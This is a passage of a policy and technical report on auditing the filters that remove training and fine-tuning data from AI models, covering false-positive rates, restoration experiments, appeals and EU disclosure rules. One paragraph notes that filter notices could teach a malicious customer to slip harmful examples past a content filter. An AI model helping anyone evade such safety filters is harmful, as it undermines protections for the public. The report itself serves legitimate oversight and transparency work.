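The provider can use the scores in the audit record to see which change would help most. Suppose that 500,000 of the 1.5 million discarded medical documents scored just above the threshold, and that specialists judge 90% of those legitimate. Raising the threshold enough to keep them would recover 450,000 legitimate documents and cut the medical false-positive rate from 4.3% to 2.2%, but it would also let in 50,000 documents that the filter had correctly removed. The provider would have to compare models again to find out whether those 50,000 made the model more dangerous.

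If legitimate documents are spread evenly across the scores, moving the threshold won't help much. The provider could then retrain the classifier on the specialists' judgments, or drop listed words that mostly match ordinary medical text. Reflection developed its quality filters similarly, inspecting what each proposed rule would remove and keep before choosing one.

The next audit needs a new sample, because a filter adjusted to handle the first 1,600 documents correctly will make fewer errors on those documents than on the millions nobody has read.

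### Auditing a refusal-based filter

Specialists can judge how useful an answer is to their profession, but not whether training on it weakens a model's refusals. A provider auditing a refusal-based filter should therefore divide the removed examples into groups and train a model on each group to see whether its refusals weaken.

Reddy and colleagues took a first step by describing groups of examples that their filter often removed from Tulu 3, including records of software tools failing and arithmetic word problems. They present these groups as possible causes of weaker refusals. To test that, a provider could restore one group at a time, fine-tune the model again and measure what improves and what gets worse.

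Suppose a filter removes 2,000 of a hospital's 10,000 training examples. The table gives invented results for restoring each of three groups:

| Examples restored | Harmful requests answered | Score on clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 70% |
| 500 treatment protocols | 13% | 77% |
| 600 explanations of test results | 17% | 74% |
| 900 answers to general-knowledge questions | 22% | 70% |

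Removing the protocols lowers the clinical score by 7 points and reduces harmful answers by only 1 point, so the provider should restore them to the hospital's training data. Removing the general-knowledge answers does not hurt performance on clinical tasks and prevents many harmful answers. The case for restoring the explanations of test results is less clear, but the provider might restore them along with some extra safety examples.

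Cao and colleagues found that the share of harmful requests a model answers can vary by about 5 percentage points through chance alone, so the provider would have to repeat each run several times. It should also test the final combination of groups, because two groups that do little damage separately could do more together.

### Appeals for fine-tuning customers

Providers seem not to have published any appeals procedure for customers whose fine-tuning data they filter. A workable one would start by telling the customer which examples the filter removed, and whether it removed them for their content or for their expected effect on refusals. Without that notice, a hospital might conclude that fine-tuning doesn't work when the provider had removed its treatment protocols from the training data.

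For a content-based filter, the customer could explain what a removed example is for, and a reviewer who knows the field could decide whether to restore it. A penetration-testing firm might show that a piece of exploit code comes from a training course. The reviewer should not be the person who set the filter's threshold.

That kind of evidence doesn't settle whether a refusal-based removal was justified, so the customer should be able to ask for a group test like the one above. If restoring the group barely changes the share of harmful requests that the model answers, the provider should restore the group. If the change is large, the provider could offer to keep the examples and add refusals of plainly harmful requests.

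A malicious customer could use the notices to learn how to get harmful examples past a content-based filter. To reduce this risk, a provider could reasonably withhold scores, limit the number of appeals and identify customers before accepting an appeal. Testing the finished model for harmful behaviour is a better safeguard than secrecy, because it could also catch examples that the filter missed.

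Appeals can't replace random sampling. A large hospital is more likely to appeal than a small clinic, so a provider that counted only successful appeals would learn most about customers with large staffs.

### Objections to auditing

A collection of the text a weapons filter removed would be useful to someone who wanted to build a weapon. Most of the text was already on the public web, but the filter has gathered it and ranked it by danger. This is a good reason to restrict access to the collection, but not to avoid auditing it. Reviewers can read samples on computers with no internet connection, and the provider can delete the full collection after drawing the samples. Researchers already restrict some material of this kind. For example, the papers used to build the word list for *Deep Ignorance* are available only to people who register (O'Brien et al.).

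The risk of disclosing what was removed depends on the filter. A list of court judgments that a toxicity classifier removed wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and the examples that a refusal-based filter removes look harmless by design. Reddy and colleagues released their filtered version of Tulu 3, and the original is also public, so anyone can compare the two to see what the filter discarded. But a provider generally can't lawfully keep images of child sexual abuse, so it should record how many it removed and leave them out of the review.

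Experts will disagree about dual-use documents, and a single percentage would hide this. Suppose two doctors each judge 60% of the medical sample legitimate, but they agree on only 85% of the documents. Cohen's kappa is then:

*κ* = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The observed agreement, *a*, is 0.85. The agreement expected by chance, *e*, is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. Kappa is therefore 0.33 / 0.48, or 0.69.

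The two doctors agreed that 52.5% of the documents were legitimate and disagreed about another 15%. The legitimate share is therefore between 52.5% and 67.5%, depending on who is right about the disputed documents. That range is wider than the sampling margin, so writing a clearer standard would reduce the uncertainty more than reading more documents. The provider should publish the whole range, because disagreement between competent doctors is useful information about the filter.

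Retraining takes more computation than any other part of the audit, but most of the steps don't require it. Running a filter again takes comparatively little. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model did. A provider can also compare small models first. Reflection tested changes to Beam's pretraining on a series of models with roughly 0.3 billion to 6 billion active parameters (the parameters a model uses for any one token).

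Reflection measured the effect of each change as compute efficiency, the inverse of the slowdown that Rathi and Radford reported. If filtering gave a compute efficiency of 0.9 on medical text, the filtered model would predict that text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 90% of the compute. Reflection treated differences of less than 5% as noise and found little useful signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters.

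Small models also need a proportionally small pool of text. A full training run may repeat some documents several times, whereas a short run on the same pool would show the model each document at most once. Reflection shrank the pool for its smaller models to keep repetition about the same. Without that adjustment, a provider could misjudge how much a model learns from a few pages on a rare disease.

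Small models are a poor guide to how larger models refuse requests. When Reflection enlarged a model used in Beam's safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data, the rate of over-refusal fell by 48.7% and performance on harmful requests became 3.1% worse. Small models also can't do most expert tasks. A sensible compromise would be for the provider to use pairs of small models to find the fields where filtering does measurable damage, and to train a larger pair only when considering a major change to the filter.

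Publishing example documents, a filter's word list or a table of the dangerous subjects it often misses could help people misuse the model. But a false-positive rate of 4.3% for medical text would be almost useless to an attacker. Providers could publish the rate of wrongful removals for each broad field, along with the standard used to judge them, the sample size and how closely reviewers agreed, and share details of missed material only with regulators.

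A provider could still make its results look better by choosing a generous standard or combining a badly affected field with a larger one. This would be harder if an outside body drew the samples and approved the standard and the list of fields.

### What developers disclose now

Reflection's technical report on Beam shows how uneven disclosure is in 2026. It gives removal rates for each stage of quality filtering, including the 15.4% of science and technology text that one set of rules removed. Its single paragraph on safety filtering of the pretraining data lists what Reflection removed (duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data) but gives no removal rate or error rate. Reflection plans to add filters for individual harms in future models, and those could affect specialists much more.

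Research papers often describe their filtering more openly. *Alignment Pretraining* acknowledges that its keyword filter favoured catching everything over precision and would probably be unsuitable for a commercial model. O'Brien and colleagues published examples of the documents they removed. Commercial reports more often resemble Beam's. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports also found that recent ones tend to be vague about filtering.

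Even an unusually open developer can leave out the figures an audit would produce. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a model trained on public data with an emphasis on law, medicine and science. The institute names the type of toxicity classifier it used and links to its training data. It doesn't report how much text the classifier removed or how often it was wrong, so a lawyer can't tell whether the classifier discarded court judgments that quote slurs. Outsiders could find out, because the institute has released or promised to release its data and the code that prepared it.

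### What the EU's rules require

The institute published that summary because the EU's AI Act requires one from every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including open-source models. The summary must follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which does not require filter error rates. In the section on filtering, providers only have to describe in general terms the measures, such as keyword lists and classifiers, that they use to remove illegal content, and they don't have to reveal trade secrets.

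That leaves out most of the losses that matter to specialists. A paper on viral hepatitis is legal, so a provider doesn't have to mention a filter that removes it. Under the template, providers also report the size of the training data after processing, so the totals don't include discarded text. The template doesn't cover data that customers supply to fine-tune a model for their own use either.

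Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024) proposed a more demanding template, in which providers would describe their filtering methods in detail, including how they chose the cut-off point for keeping content. But the European Commission decided to protect confidential information about exactly how providers curate their data. Under the proposal, outsiders would have learned how strict a filter was, though not how many of its removals were mistakes.

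The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. The documentation form in its transparency chapter doesn't require error rates either. Providers give a general description of how they cleaned their data, in a recommended 300 words, and describe any methods for detecting unsuitable sources, in a recommended 400. Companies that build products on the model receive the first description, but only regulators can request the second.

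Those companies can also ask for further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the provider should normally reply within 14 days. A firm building software for hospitals could argue that the medical false-positive rate qualifies, but the provider could refuse by citing confidentiality. The transparency commitments generally don't cover free and open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk. This gap matters because developers of open models have the strongest safety reason to filter pretraining data.

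Compliance with the public summary rule has improved from a very low level. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. Its 242 measures for grading summaries include 17 on data processing. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* site has since found 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that appear to need one. One of the 46 is gpt-oss, which OpenAI pretrained on data it had filtered to remove hazardous biology.

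Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and providers that don't comply risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Many of the summaries are still vague. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises Microsoft for writing that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did. On the lab's site, the summary for Fable 5.1 has a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+. Apertus 1.5 has a B+ and an A+, but even a top grade for usefulness doesn't mean a provider has disclosed its filter's errors.

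EU law is stricter about moderation of live services. The Digital Services Act requires online services to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company completed the Act's standard templates for parts of Claude.ai, even though the format didn't always suit a chatbot. The completed templates show that an AI company can report on automated decisions in a standard form, although they cover moderation of the service rather than filtering of training data.

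Providers could add a false-positive rate for each field to the training-content summary without a change in the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they can include voluntary information in every section.
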